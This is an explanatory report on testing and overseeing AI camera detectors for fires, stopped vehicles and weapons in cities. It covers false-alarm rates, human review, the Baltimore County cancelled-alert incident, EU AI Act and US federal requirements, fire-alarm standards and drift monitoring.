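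National Highways also commissioned an independent review of its test. The review found the method statistically meaningful but recommended looking at more frequent testing, automation, and longer tests where few vehicles stop. Errors can last for years without outside checks. Speed cameras on the same company's roads wrongly activated 2,650 times between 2021 and 2025, and the fault was discovered through a driver's dashcam, as reported in Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas caused* (2026).

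Few cities have a regulator for their alarms, but a city could have a university or another city's control room review a randomly chosen day of its footage, and publish the counts used to calculate each percentage.

### Alarms from existing cameras

National Highways has also tried detecting stopped vehicles with its existing CCTV, which is closer to what a city would do. A large trial in 2020 sent operators alerts about stationary vehicles and congestion. According to Highways, a consultants' report for the regulator described the precision as high, which means that few alerts were false, but the system could still have missed many stopped vehicles. Highways also reported that in a second trial, winter light and weather reduced performance only slightly.

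The company didn't deploy the system. The consultants objected mainly to the cameras rather than the software, because each camera points one way until an operator turns it and the video feeds were not reliable enough. The company has since been developing video analysis to automate the radar tests and extend them beyond 24 hours. That could solve the problem of small samples, but reviewers would still have to watch some of the footage in full to find stops that both the software and the radar missed.

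A test in Broward County, Florida, in early 2025 had less encouraging results. Three commercial systems analysed video from six existing traffic cameras, and each vendor chose its own settings. These shares of the stopped-vehicle alerts were false:

| System | Off-peak | Rush hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 44% |
| 2 | 56% | 59% |
| 3 | 41% | 81% |

Stop-and-go traffic was a major cause of false alerts, as it had been for the English radars before the software fix. The systems also flagged glare, reflections, shadows and construction barrels as stopped vehicles. A single camera produced about half of System 2's false alerts. In rain, 42 of its 45 alerts were false. The systems detected some incidents missing from the official records, but these were mainly vehicles on the hard shoulder and in work zones. The evaluation compared alerts with video clips and incident records, not with a full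 day of footage, so it doesn't measure the share of stopped vehicles that each system missed.

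## Can a human check stop a false alarm from becoming an emergency response?

A careful operator can stop most false alarms, but will also reject some real ones and can't catch an event that raised no alarm. The check also fails if people who saw the alarm don't learn that the operator has cancelled it. In 2025, armed police arrived at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, 17 minutes after reviewers had cancelled an alert about a student there.

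### What an operator can and can't add

Operators help most when they have information that the detector lacks. ALERTCalifornia, a network of wildfire cameras run by the University of California San Diego, sends smoke alerts to the state's fire dispatch centres. According to UC San Diego, trained emergency managers can pan, tilt and zoom the cameras to confirm a fire. Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026) reports that the command centres also have to tell wildfires from drifting fog and controlled burning of farm waste. Farm fires produce real smoke, so even a perfect smoke detector would report them, and someone has to find out whether the burn was planned. In a city, the operator might phone a bus depot to ask whether a white cloud behind its workshop is steam.

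Human review of alerts doesn't help with a fire that raises no alarm. California's state fire agency, CAL FIRE, had 7,553 wildfires in its area in 2024, and the cameras detected 1,668 of them, or 22%, according to Rogers in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*. Staff couldn't have found the other 5,885 by reviewing alerts.

Automatic alarms can make people less likely to notice a fire that the detector misses. In the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?*, CAL FIRE's Phillip SeLegue says that staff used to monitor several high-risk areas on screen, but now only have to look up when the AI detects something. This makes their work less tiring, but fewer people may be watching when the AI misses a fire.

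### The time a check takes

Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check each alarm. The illustrative city with 500 cameras receives about 50 fire alarms a day, so checking them all takes about 25 minutes. But someone has to be available at all hours, and covering one desk around the clock takes about five full-time staff.

The average also doesn't show bursts of false alarms. A sunset, for example, could cause 60 within 15 minutes, and one operator can check only 30 in that time. If a real fire triggers an alarm at the end of the burst, the operator won't get to it for another 15 minutes, unless the software groups the alarms or a second operator helps.

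How much a delay matters depends on the event. California's cameras sometimes flagged an incident more than 20 minutes before the first emergency call, so a one-minute check used up little of that lead. A minute matters more when a car has stopped in a live motorway lane. If the lane carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 17 reach the stopped car during the check.

### A two-stage calculation

In a year, the illustrative city has 50 visible fires and receives 45 true alarms and 18,250 false ones. If the operator passes on a share *a* of the true alarms and a share *b* of the false ones, then:

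share of passed alarms that are real = 45*a* / (45*a* + 18,250*b*)

Here are four invented cases:

| Operator | True alarms rejected | False alarms passed | Fires passed on | False call-outs | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 45 | 18,250 | 1 in 407 |
| Passes anything doubtful | 2% | 10% | 44 | 1,825 | 1 in 42 |
| Careful | 10% | 2% | 40 or 41 | 365 | 1 in 10 |
| Rejects nearly everything | 40% | 0.5% | 27 | 91 | 1 in 4 |

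At £150 per false call, the careful operator reduces the yearly cost from £2.7 million to about £55,000. The operator also misses four or five more fires, which lowers the overall detection rate from 90% to 81%. Nine out of ten call-outs are still false. For half of them to be real, this operator could pass on no more than one false alarm in about 450.

The operator who rejects nearly every alarm causes the fewest false call-outs, but the fire service hears about only 27 of the 50 fires. A city that judges its control room only by false call-outs would reward this operator.

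### Alarm fatigue and too much trust

If five operators shared the city's alarms equally, each would see about 3,650 false alarms and nine real ones a year. In visual search experiments, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, so a careful operator may become less careful over time. England's road regulator raised a similar concern about the motorway radars.

People can also trust a detector too much. ZeroEyes, a company that looks for guns on schools' existing cameras, has human analysts confirm each detection before it notifies anyone. TechSpot reports that this check apparently failed in December 2025, when an alert for a gun that was actually a clarinet put a Florida middle school on lockdown. WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) cites a police report saying that the student held it like a shouldered rifle, and that officers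 recognised the instrument when they reviewed the security cameras. The analysts may have deferred to the software or seen the same resemblance themselves. Either way, the analysts and the detector made the same mistake, so their errors weren't independent.

A deployer can measure how often operators forward false alarms and how often they reject real fires. Crews discover forwarded false alarms when they find no fire. Wrong rejections usually go unnoticed, so the deployer has to add recordings of real fires to the operators' queue without identifying them. If operators forward all 29 recordings in such a test, this supports a forwarding rate above 90% for real fires. The software must intercept these test alarms before they reach the dispatcher.

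### California's wildfire cameras

California is the favourable case. Over nearly two months of a 2023 trial at six command centres there, the AI flagged 128 incidents before anyone had called 911. Staff confirmed 77 of them (60%) as fires, compared with one in 407 in the illustrative city.

But the 60% describes the AI and its reviewers together. KESQ reports that a team first checks the AI's possible smoke columns, some of which turn out to be dust or clouds. Those that could be fires are called "anomalies" and go to the dispatch centres, where people check them again. If the 128 incidents had already passed the first check, the AI alone raised more than 51 false alarms. SeLegue says in the Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* that CAL FIRE still has trained staff review every alert.

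Later figures show that the system is useful, although they don't always agree:

- For 2024, Rogers reports that 636 of the 1,668 fires the cameras picked up were detected before any emergency call. That is 38% of those fires and 8% of all fires in CAL FIRE's area. Firehouse's *FireFusion 2025* (2025) instead says that the AI detected 22% of fires before the call, but 22% is the share that the cameras picked up at all, so the article probably confuses the two.
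- For 2025, SeLegue gives 915 fires detected before the public reported them, in KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026).
- SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California* (2026), based on a camera maker's announcement, quotes SeLegue as saying that the system alerted CAL FIRE to 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them before any 911 report. That would be over 1,800 fires, about twice as many.

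The 915 may cover only land for which the state is responsible. Cal OES's press release *Governor Newsom highlights robust investments in fire prevention and cutting-edge firefighting technology* gives a similar figure, "over 900", for state lands only. None of these figures includes the number of false alerts, so they can't show whether the 60% from the trial has improved.

A city with a downloaded detector shouldn't expect similar results. CAL FIRE says its model learned to tell smoke from other particles using the network's own recordings, and staff confirmations provide further training data. The developers also had to train it to ignore steam from the Geysers, a geothermal field north of San Francisco. Without retraining, a detector would keep reporting that steam unless someone masked it.

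Cities also have less to gain from early detection. *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) notes that people in populated areas usually spot and report fires quickly. The cameras' best results come from places like the hills near Auburn, where a 2:33 a.m. alert brought engines to a fire that nobody had reported. Crews put it out before it spread beyond an area 30 feet square.

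### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

The unfavourable case concerns weapons rather than fire or traffic, but the system has the same structure. Baltimore County's schools connected a pre-trained weapon detector from the company Omnilert to more than 7,000 existing cameras. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who turned out to have a crisp packet. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

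| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department official review and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Police pointed guns at the 16-year-old and handcuffed him, but found only the packet. According to an early news report, the cancellation came after the search, but the official timeline and a later investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education both place it before the principal's call.

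The principal did not notice the cancellation until after police had cleared the school grounds. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text.

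Under the school system's rules, only the central safety office was supposed to call the police, and the principal received the alert "for awareness". But people tend to act on a message that a student may have a gun, even when the rules don't call for it. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, yet the principal still took this one seriously, so alarm fatigue doesn't seem to have been the problem.

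The Independent reports that Omnilert told CBS News Baltimore its system "operated as designed" because it detected a possible threat and sent it for human review. The school superintendent also said the program did what it was supposed to do. The detection and the review did work as intended, but a system that leaves a cancelled alert looking active on someone's phone is badly designed. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with the app so everyone sees the same format, and training staff and police twice a year.

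Four students have since sued Omnilert, the school system and the county (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). In their complaint, filed on 17 November 2026, they allege that officials used the technology without protocols to protect against false alerts.

### Look, warn, send one, send all

An alarm doesn't have to lead either to nothing or to a full emergency response. The RAND researcher Patrick Roberts told Pineda and Peterson that even a correct detection doesn't settle whether to send help, monitor the fire or consider an evacuation. A city can match the response to the evidence:

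| Response | Evidence needed | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the clip and nearby cameras | One alarm | About 30 seconds of an operator's time |
| Set a warning sign or phone the site | The operator can't rule out an emergency | Drivers slow down, or someone at the site has to check |
| Send one unit | The operator sees a likely fire or crash | One crew is away from its station |
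| Send everything | Someone on site confirms it, or it is clearly large on camera | The area loses much of its cover |

A minor, reversible response can come before the human check, as warning signs do on England's motorways. This order suits a danger that grows with every passing car.

Sending one fire engine first avoids many journeys. The careful operator passes on about 405 alarms a year. If a full response is three engines, sending all three every time takes about 1,215 journeys. Sending one first, and two more only to the 40 or so real fires, takes fewer than 500, but the other two engines reach the real fires later. Operators can shorten that delay by sending more engines at once when they can see on camera that more are needed. According to Firehouse, California's command centres do this when a fire looks big.

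Fire services' rules for automatic alarms also affect how they respond to camera alarms. Watts found that some English services wait for an emergency call or a second alarm, so they might send nobody to a camera alarm that the software forwards automatically. An operator who can see flames can make the emergency call, so the city should agree with its fire service beforehand on what counts as confirmation.

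### Testing how a cancellation travels

Shadow mode measures the detector and can measure the operator, but it doesn't show what happens after someone passes on or cancels an alarm. Testing this stage requires exercises with the dispatcher and the fire service, using alarms that everyone involved knows are staged.

The more people receive an alert, the more likely it is that someone will miss its cancellation and still think the alarm is live. If 15 people receive an alert and each notices a cancellation 95% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of them will miss it 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Training that raised each person's rate to 99% would lower that chance to 14%. Sending the alert to only two people would lower it to 10% without any training.

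The exercise should cancel alarms at several points, including after the dispatcher takes the call and after a crew leaves. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. A cancellation in the city's own software may therefore never reach the crew. One named person should have to phone the dispatcher and wait until the crew acknowledges the cancellation.

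Some exercises should take place at night, because an alert can go through different people then. At Kenwood, the school's officer called the local precinct because the alert came after school hours. The testers should also write down what the last person in the chain hears, since "possible smoke on one camera, not confirmed" can easily become "fire at the bus depot" after two phone calls.

At least one exercise should include a wrong cancellation, in which the operator dismisses a real smoke plume as steam. A long cooldown after the cancellation would silence further alarms as the fire grows, so the software should override the cooldown when the bounding box around the smoke grows or a second camera detects smoke.

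## What do law and product standards require of the deployer?

As of December 2026, few AI laws require a city to test a downloaded detector before acting on its alarms. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require tests for some uses, mainly by the system's supplier. A US federal memorandum already requires such tests, but only by federal agencies. Fire-alarm standards are used to certify complete products, not a free model running on street cameras.

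### Which alarms are high-risk in the EU?

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are defined through two annexes. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those for lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and the two relevant here are safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, and systems for dispatching emergency services or deciding which call-outs come first. Annex I will rarely matter to a city, because it doesn't include the rules on construction products, under which European manufacturers certify ordinary fire detectors.

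These rules changed in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes in a copy of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May to explain the two lists. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the guidelines anyway, and reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

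Under the Commission's draft, a listed use stays on the list even if a person checks the alarm before sending a fire engine, because classification depends on what the system is for. The Commission also treats linked programs as one system, so a city can't claim that its detector falls outside the list because a separate program places the emergency call.

### A stopped-vehicle alarm

The Act now defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. A tool used solely for convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. On a plain reading, an alarm meant to prevent crashes into a broken-down car is a safety component.

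The draft guidelines interpret the road-traffic entry much more narrowly. They require the component to directly protect the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure, which fits a sensor that keeps heavy lorries off a weak bridge better than it fits a camera that detects stopped cars. They also limit the entry to road authorities and traffic-system operators that a member state has formally identified as critical entities, meaning organisations whose failure would disrupt essential services. They exclude public bodies for which traffic management isn't an essential part of their work. Many ordinary cities may therefore have no high-risk traffic systems.

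For a city that is a critical entity, the examples in the draft suggest that whether a system is high-risk depends more on the action it triggers than on what it detects. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while a platform that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes is not. In the section on electricity, the European Commission excludes a system that warns grid operators of a coming fault, because it is one precaution among several and a false warning does not cause an outage by itself.

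By analogy, a stopped-vehicle alarm that only shows an operator a clip is probably not high-risk, while one that closes a lane by itself probably is. The analogy is weaker if the city has come to depend on the alarm, for example by ending patrols and no longer asking anyone to watch the screens. Missing a stopped car is then more dangerous than before, and the detector's failure looks much more like one that endangers people. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup exists, so a city should record which other safeguards it has kept.

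### A fire alarm that reaches the dispatcher

The emergency-services entry covers systems that evaluate emergency calls from people, dispatch first responders or set priorities among dispatches, whether or not the city is a critical entity. A camera alarm isn't a call from a person, so the Commission includes systems that alert services to an emergency only if they are specifically meant to help decide when or where to send help.

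In its wildfire examples, a system that predicts how a fire will spread is high-risk if it automatically triggers a dispatch or clearly recommends where to put crews, even if staff make the decisions. The entry does not cover tools that detect early signs of a disaster before anyone has called for help, provided they have no link to dispatching.

So an alarm that reads "possible smoke, camera 12" and opens a video clip is probably out of scope, while one that reads "send one engine to the bus depot" is in scope. Software that sorts camera alarms by confidence for a dispatcher who works down the list is a less obvious case, because it comes close to setting priorities.

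The Act also exempts some systems within a listed use if they pose no significant risk. Of the four grounds for exemption, the relevant one covers systems that only prepare for a human assessment. The draft applies this ground to a tool that interprets flood or wildfire risk in advance, when analysts and a commander confirm what follows. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

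An exempt system must not materially influence the outcome, and a smoke alarm influences it a great deal if nobody would have looked at camera 12 without the alarm. It would therefore be safer for a city to rely on the absence of any link to dispatch than to claim the exemption by arguing that its alarm also merely prepares an operator's assessment.

| What the system does | Likely classification under the draft |
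|---|---|
| Counts vehicles for planning | Not high-risk |
| Shows an operator a stopped car | Probably not high-risk while other safeguards remain |
| Changes traffic signals or closes a lane | High-risk if a critical entity uses it |
| Shows an operator possible smoke | Probably not high-risk |
| Recommends or triggers sending a crew | High-risk |

### From when?

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, days before that deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include both cases above, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

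Systems already in service on the starting date come under the Act only once their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A city that switches on a dispatch system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply. Replacing the detector in 2028 would probably count as a significant change and end that grace period early.

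### What the provider owes

The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The provider has most of the technical duties.

A provider of a high-risk system must test it before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The Act doesn't set those thresholds, but it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could lower them. Warnings about low light, fog and steam, which Intel's model card omits, would belong there.

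None of these articles specifically requires a supplier to report false alarms per camera-day. A supplier could declare an mAP, add a sentence about fog and argue that it has complied, so a city that wants a usable number should require it in the contract.

The Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended purpose, and to take into account, as far as that purpose requires, the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will run. For a detector sold for street cameras in general, that plausibly means images from many cameras, in the right climate and at night. It would be hard to show that training data from home fires meets this requirement for a road tunnel. But the Act does not specify how similar the data must be to the conditions of use, so two competent assessors could disagree about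 whether a detector trained in Madrid meets the requirement for use in Helsinki.

The provider also has to build in event logging and a way for people to override or stop the system. It must keep technical documentation for ten years.

### What the deployer owes

The deployer's duties are lighter and don't explicitly require a local test, but they are hard to meet without one.

The city has to use the system according to its instructions. Where it controls the input data, as it does when it owns the cameras, it must also make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the instructions specify daytime video at least 1,080 pixels high and the city connects a night-time stream 240 pixels high, the city is responsible for the error, even if the detector performs exactly as its provider declared. The city is also responsible if an operator has turned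 a camera away from the road or nobody has cleaned the lens.

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to exercise it. An operator who is not allowed to cancel an alarm lacks the authority, and one who faces 60 alarms in 15 minutes arguably lacks the support. The provider must design the system so that these people can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

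Deployers must monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider or distributor and the national authority, and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A missed fire could count if people died while the control room was relying on the detector, but it would be hard to prove that the miss led to the deaths, because a missed fire leaves no alarm in the log.

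If the deployer can't reach the provider, the reporting rules for providers apply to the deployer instead. The provider may well be unreachable if someone posted the model online two years ago under a user name.

The city has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. In French tunnels, however, the limit for footage is one month, so for the next five months the city could tell from the logs that an alarm went off, but not whether anything was on fire. Reviewers should record the outcome of each alarm while they can still watch the clip.

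Public bodies also may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Before using a high-risk system for dispatch, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who could suffer if it fails and how people can complain. The Act exempts road-traffic safety components from that assessment.

The Act exempts most research and testing done before a system goes into service, but not tests in real-world conditions, which have their own rules. A provider that plans to run a high-risk system in shadow mode on live public cameras should check those rules first, even if the alarms trigger no response.

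### When the city becomes the provider

A city can become a provider without selling anything, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Suppose the city's IT department downloads a fire detector, adds a five-frame rule and connects the result to the dispatch software. The city has then developed an AI system and put it into service, presumably under its own name, which makes it both provider and deployer.

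If a contractor builds the same thing and delivers it under the contractor's name, the contractor is the provider. But the city can still take over that role later, in three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, for example by relabelling it "CitySafe". A contract can assign the duties differently.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. Connecting a visitor-counting or smoke-viewing tool to dispatch could do this.
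- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system. That means a change which the provider's original assessment didn't foresee, and which affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

Fine-tuning can fall into the last group. Raising a threshold within the range given in the instructions shouldn't, but retraining the detector on 3,000 local images might, because it changes every figure the provider declared. This gives a frozen detector a small legal advantage, though not enough to justify keeping one that misses half the city's buses. It would be better for the provider to include local fine-tuning in its original assessment, since changes planned there don't count as substantial modifications.

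The definition of purpose covers sales materials and promotional statements as well as the manual, so a supplier that advertises automatic dispatch can't easily disclaim that use in a footnote.

### A model downloaded without guarantees

The AI Act largely exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption ends when someone puts one into service as a high-risk system. A city that connects a hobbyist's general fire detector to dispatch must therefore meet all of a provider's obligations, even though the hobbyist who posted it may have none.

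The city also can't count on help from a detector's original developers. Normally, when a new provider takes over a system, the original one has to hand over documentation, explain known weaknesses and give technical access for testing. That duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Commercial suppliers of components must sign a written agreement to provide the necessary information, but the Act exempts those who publish components under an open licence, unless they publish a general-purpose AI model. The original developers of a small fire detector would probably not have to explain their training images to the city.

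The requirements for data cover training as well as testing. Local validation measures the detector's errors, but it can't show which photographs the developer used, who labelled them or whether test images leaked into the training set. On a strict reading, a city therefore can't lawfully use a detector with an undocumented history for dispatch after December 2027, however well it performs on local cameras.

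The Act could be read more generously, because it requires data suited to the purpose, and good local results are evidence of that. But relying on a court to accept this reading would be risky for a dispatch system. Cities have three safer options. They can choose an open model whose developers have published the training data, train one themselves on documented data, or keep the alarm disconnected from dispatch and use it only to prompt an operator. The last option is by far the cheapest, and the error rates alone probably make it the right one for most cities.

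### The United States

The clearest American rule on testing before use is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. It binds only federal agencies, so city police and fire departments can use it as a model but don't have to follow it.

OMB's requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain purposes, including safety-critical functions of emergency services, traffic control systems, and fire and life safety systems within structures. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. As in the EU, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it.

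For these uses an agency has to:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results expected in real use
- write an impact assessment, have someone inside the agency who didn't work on the system review it, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk
- monitor for changes in the system and in the conditions around it
- train the operators and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe

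An agency without access to the source code or weights must still test the system, either by querying the service and observing its output or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. For a camera detector, querying the service is much better, because a vendor that receives the test footage can also train on it. OMB advises agencies to make sure that vendors don't train on test data.

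The memo exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from its required practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, although the agency should still apply the practices where it can. This is a gap because a three-month pilot that sends crews to real addresses can do as much harm per alarm as a permanent system.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found mixed results. The Department of Labor said it had met the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled some uses as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to those uses. The Department of Transportation, whose work comes closest to traffic alarms, had not published an update.

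The memo was still in use in August 2026, when the government's personnel office applied it to hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the office holds that human review alone doesn't make a use low-risk. It treats the AI's output as a principal basis for a decision if officials simply approve it, but generally not if they study the underlying record and decide for themselves. The same test works well for a control room, where operators make their own decision if they watch the live picture before calling the fire service, but only pass on the detector's if they forward an alarm text.

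State laws on AI mostly concern decisions about people, such as hiring, credit and benefits. Many of the laws on government use of AI cover only state agencies, but Texas Senate Bill 1964 of 2025 also covers local governments. Its stricter rules apply to AI that makes, or is a controlling factor in, decisions about a person's access to government services. A detector that determines whether a fire engine is sent could arguably fall under that wording, although the legislators were probably thinking of permits and benefits. Ordinary liability law also applies, and the students' lawsuit in Baltimore County may show how courts treat a city body that acts on a false alert.

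### What a fire-detector approval covers

Fire-alarm standards are much older than AI law, and some of them deal specifically with cameras. They test products.

ISO 7240-29, the international standard for video fire detectors, sets requirements, test methods and performance criteria for detectors in fire alarm systems in and around buildings. In the United States, UL certifies video smoke detectors under its document 268B, and FM Approvals certifies video fire detectors under its standard 3232. A manufacturer submits a product to one of these laboratories, which checks whether it responds to test fires and keeps working under electrical and environmental stress. The certificate covers the configuration that the laboratory tested.

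NFPA 72, the fire alarm code of the US National Fire Protection Association, governs the installation of such products in buildings. It has legal force where a state or local authority adopts it. The code requires video smoke detection to have a certification ("listing") that covers all components, including software. It also requires protection against unauthorised changes to software and settings, and retesting after any change.

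A downloaded model running on ordinary street cameras meets none of these requirements. No laboratory has tested the model together with the city's cameras, encoders and network. Each new version of the weights would need another assessment, and most streets aren't part of a building's fire alarm system. The city may still use the detector as an additional source of warnings, but it can't use it in place of a certified alarm that the law requires, such as in a bus depot or an underground station.

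Buying a certified product would meet the certification requirement, but the city would still have to test it on site. Laboratories test products with standard fires at known distances so that they can compare them fairly. They can't reproduce a particular street's lamps, fog and sunsets, or a camera's view down 150 metres of road. NFPA 72 reflects this by requiring a design for each site and an acceptance test after installation.

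A product test may also be too short to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low. If a detector raised no false alarms in 100 hours of harmless video, the 95% upper limit would still be 360 false alarms a day across 500 cameras. The certificate therefore can't replace 300 camera-days of testing on the city's own cameras.

### Duties and evidence

The AI Act rows below apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, or from the later deadline for systems already in service. A city that builds its own system must provide the evidence listed in both the provider's and the deployer's rows.

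| Duty | Source | Who bears it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the system is high-risk | AI Act, Article 6 | Provider | Written classification that states what each alarm triggers; registration if claiming an exemption |
| Test against metrics set in advance | AI Act, Article 9 | Provider | Test plan dated before the results, with counts as well as percentages |
| Use data suited to the place of use | AI Act, Article 10 | Provider | Sources of training and test images; number of cameras, places and night or fog scenes |
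| Declare accuracy and its limits | AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Provider | Instructions with error rates and the conditions that worsen them |
| Follow the instructions and supply suitable video | AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Camera list checked against the instructions |
| Assign competent human oversight | AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Training records, staffing for busy periods, results of hidden test alarms |
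| Monitor, suspend and report | AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Reviewed alarms, suspension records, incident reports |
| Keep logs for at least six months | AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Alarm log with the outcome of each alarm |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights | AI Act, Article 27 | Public deployer, for dispatch but not road traffic | Completed assessment and notice to the national authority |
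| Test before deployment and obtain an independent review | M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Test report, reviewer's comments, signed acceptance of risk |
| Use listed equipment in a required fire alarm system | NFPA 72, where adopted | Building owner and installer | Certificate that matches the installed camera and software version; on-site acceptance test |

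## How does a deployer know the test still holds months later?

The results of a local test apply to the cameras, streets and software as they were on the test days. To know whether they still hold, the deployer has to keep measuring errors with fresh labelled footage, emergency call logs, replayed clips and staged events. Automatic monitors can detect a covered lens or unusual images, but they can't measure how many fires the detector misses. A camera that fails a check should not be allowed to trigger a response until it passes again.

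### What changes after approval

A detector's score can fall by half between winter and summer even if the camera hasn't changed. Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2023), in *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge*, trained a baseline detector on February footage from a thermal camera above the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. It scored 0.307 in January and 0.144 in July. Zaben and Islam (2026), in *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, trained a detector to cope with such changes, but its mAP@50 still fell from 0.610 in February to 0.438 in April. Thermal cameras are probably an extreme case, because people and vehicles stand out less against warm ground.

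*Enhancing Video Analytics Accuracy via Real-time Automated Camera Parameter Tuning* (2021) reports that a person detector's mAP on stationary surveillance cameras varied by up to 38% between four periods of one day. A deployer checking for changes over months should therefore compare results from the same time of day, such as a September morning and a March morning.

Some changes are obvious in the image, while others leave no trace there:

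| Change | Trace in the image | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons, snow, low sun | Clear | Calendar and weather data |
| Growing vegetation | Slow loss of part of the view | Comparison with pictures from the test period |
| Roadworks | Clear, often overnight | Roadworks schedule |
| Turned camera | The scene moves, but its brightness may not change | Position data, matching of landmarks |
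| Dirt or wear on the lens | Slow loss of fine detail | Comparison with pictures from the test period |
| New firmware or compression | Often subtle | Change log |
| New detector, threshold or mask | None | Version check, replayed clips |
| New vehicle types | Hardly any, since the street looks normal | Labelled samples |

Slow changes are easy to overlook. *A Multi-Year Urban Streetlight Imagery Dataset for Visual Monitoring* (Li, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) describes 526,000 pictures taken over four years by 22 cameras on lampposts in Bristol. Pictures from one lamppost became visibly blurrier from wear and exposure. Where something blocked the camera's view of the lamp, the pictures also became steadily less like those from the first quarter, especially at night.

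Fixed cameras can still move. *So you think you can track?* (2023) measured long-term drift and movement within a day on highway cameras, and found larger errors on cameras that look far down the road. If a camera six metres up tilts by half a degree, a line that the deployer drew in the image to mark the road 150 metres away will instead mark it at 123 metres if the camera tilted down, or 192 metres if it tilted up.

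The mix of objects also changes. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) followed 546 fixed wildlife cameras and found large shifts in backgrounds and species at the same site. On a street, a new fleet of cargo bikes might cause a similar shift.

### Is the camera still working properly?

A covered camera raises no false alarms, so a city that only counts false alarms would rank it among its best. A camera-health monitor looks for this kind of fault. The one in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, from July 2026, uses simple arithmetic:

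1. It collects 12 normal frames and averages their brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, and their texture, which is the typical difference between neighbouring pixels. These averages are the reference.
2. It compares each new frame with the reference. If texture falls below 45% of the reference, brightness shifts by 20 to 45 levels, and the picture is neither very dark nor very bright, the monitor treats the lens as covered. It also looks for a sudden change of scene, mainly a jump of more than 80 brightness levels between frames.
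3. It rejects some changes that look like lighting, and can ignore the camera's switch between day and night mode.
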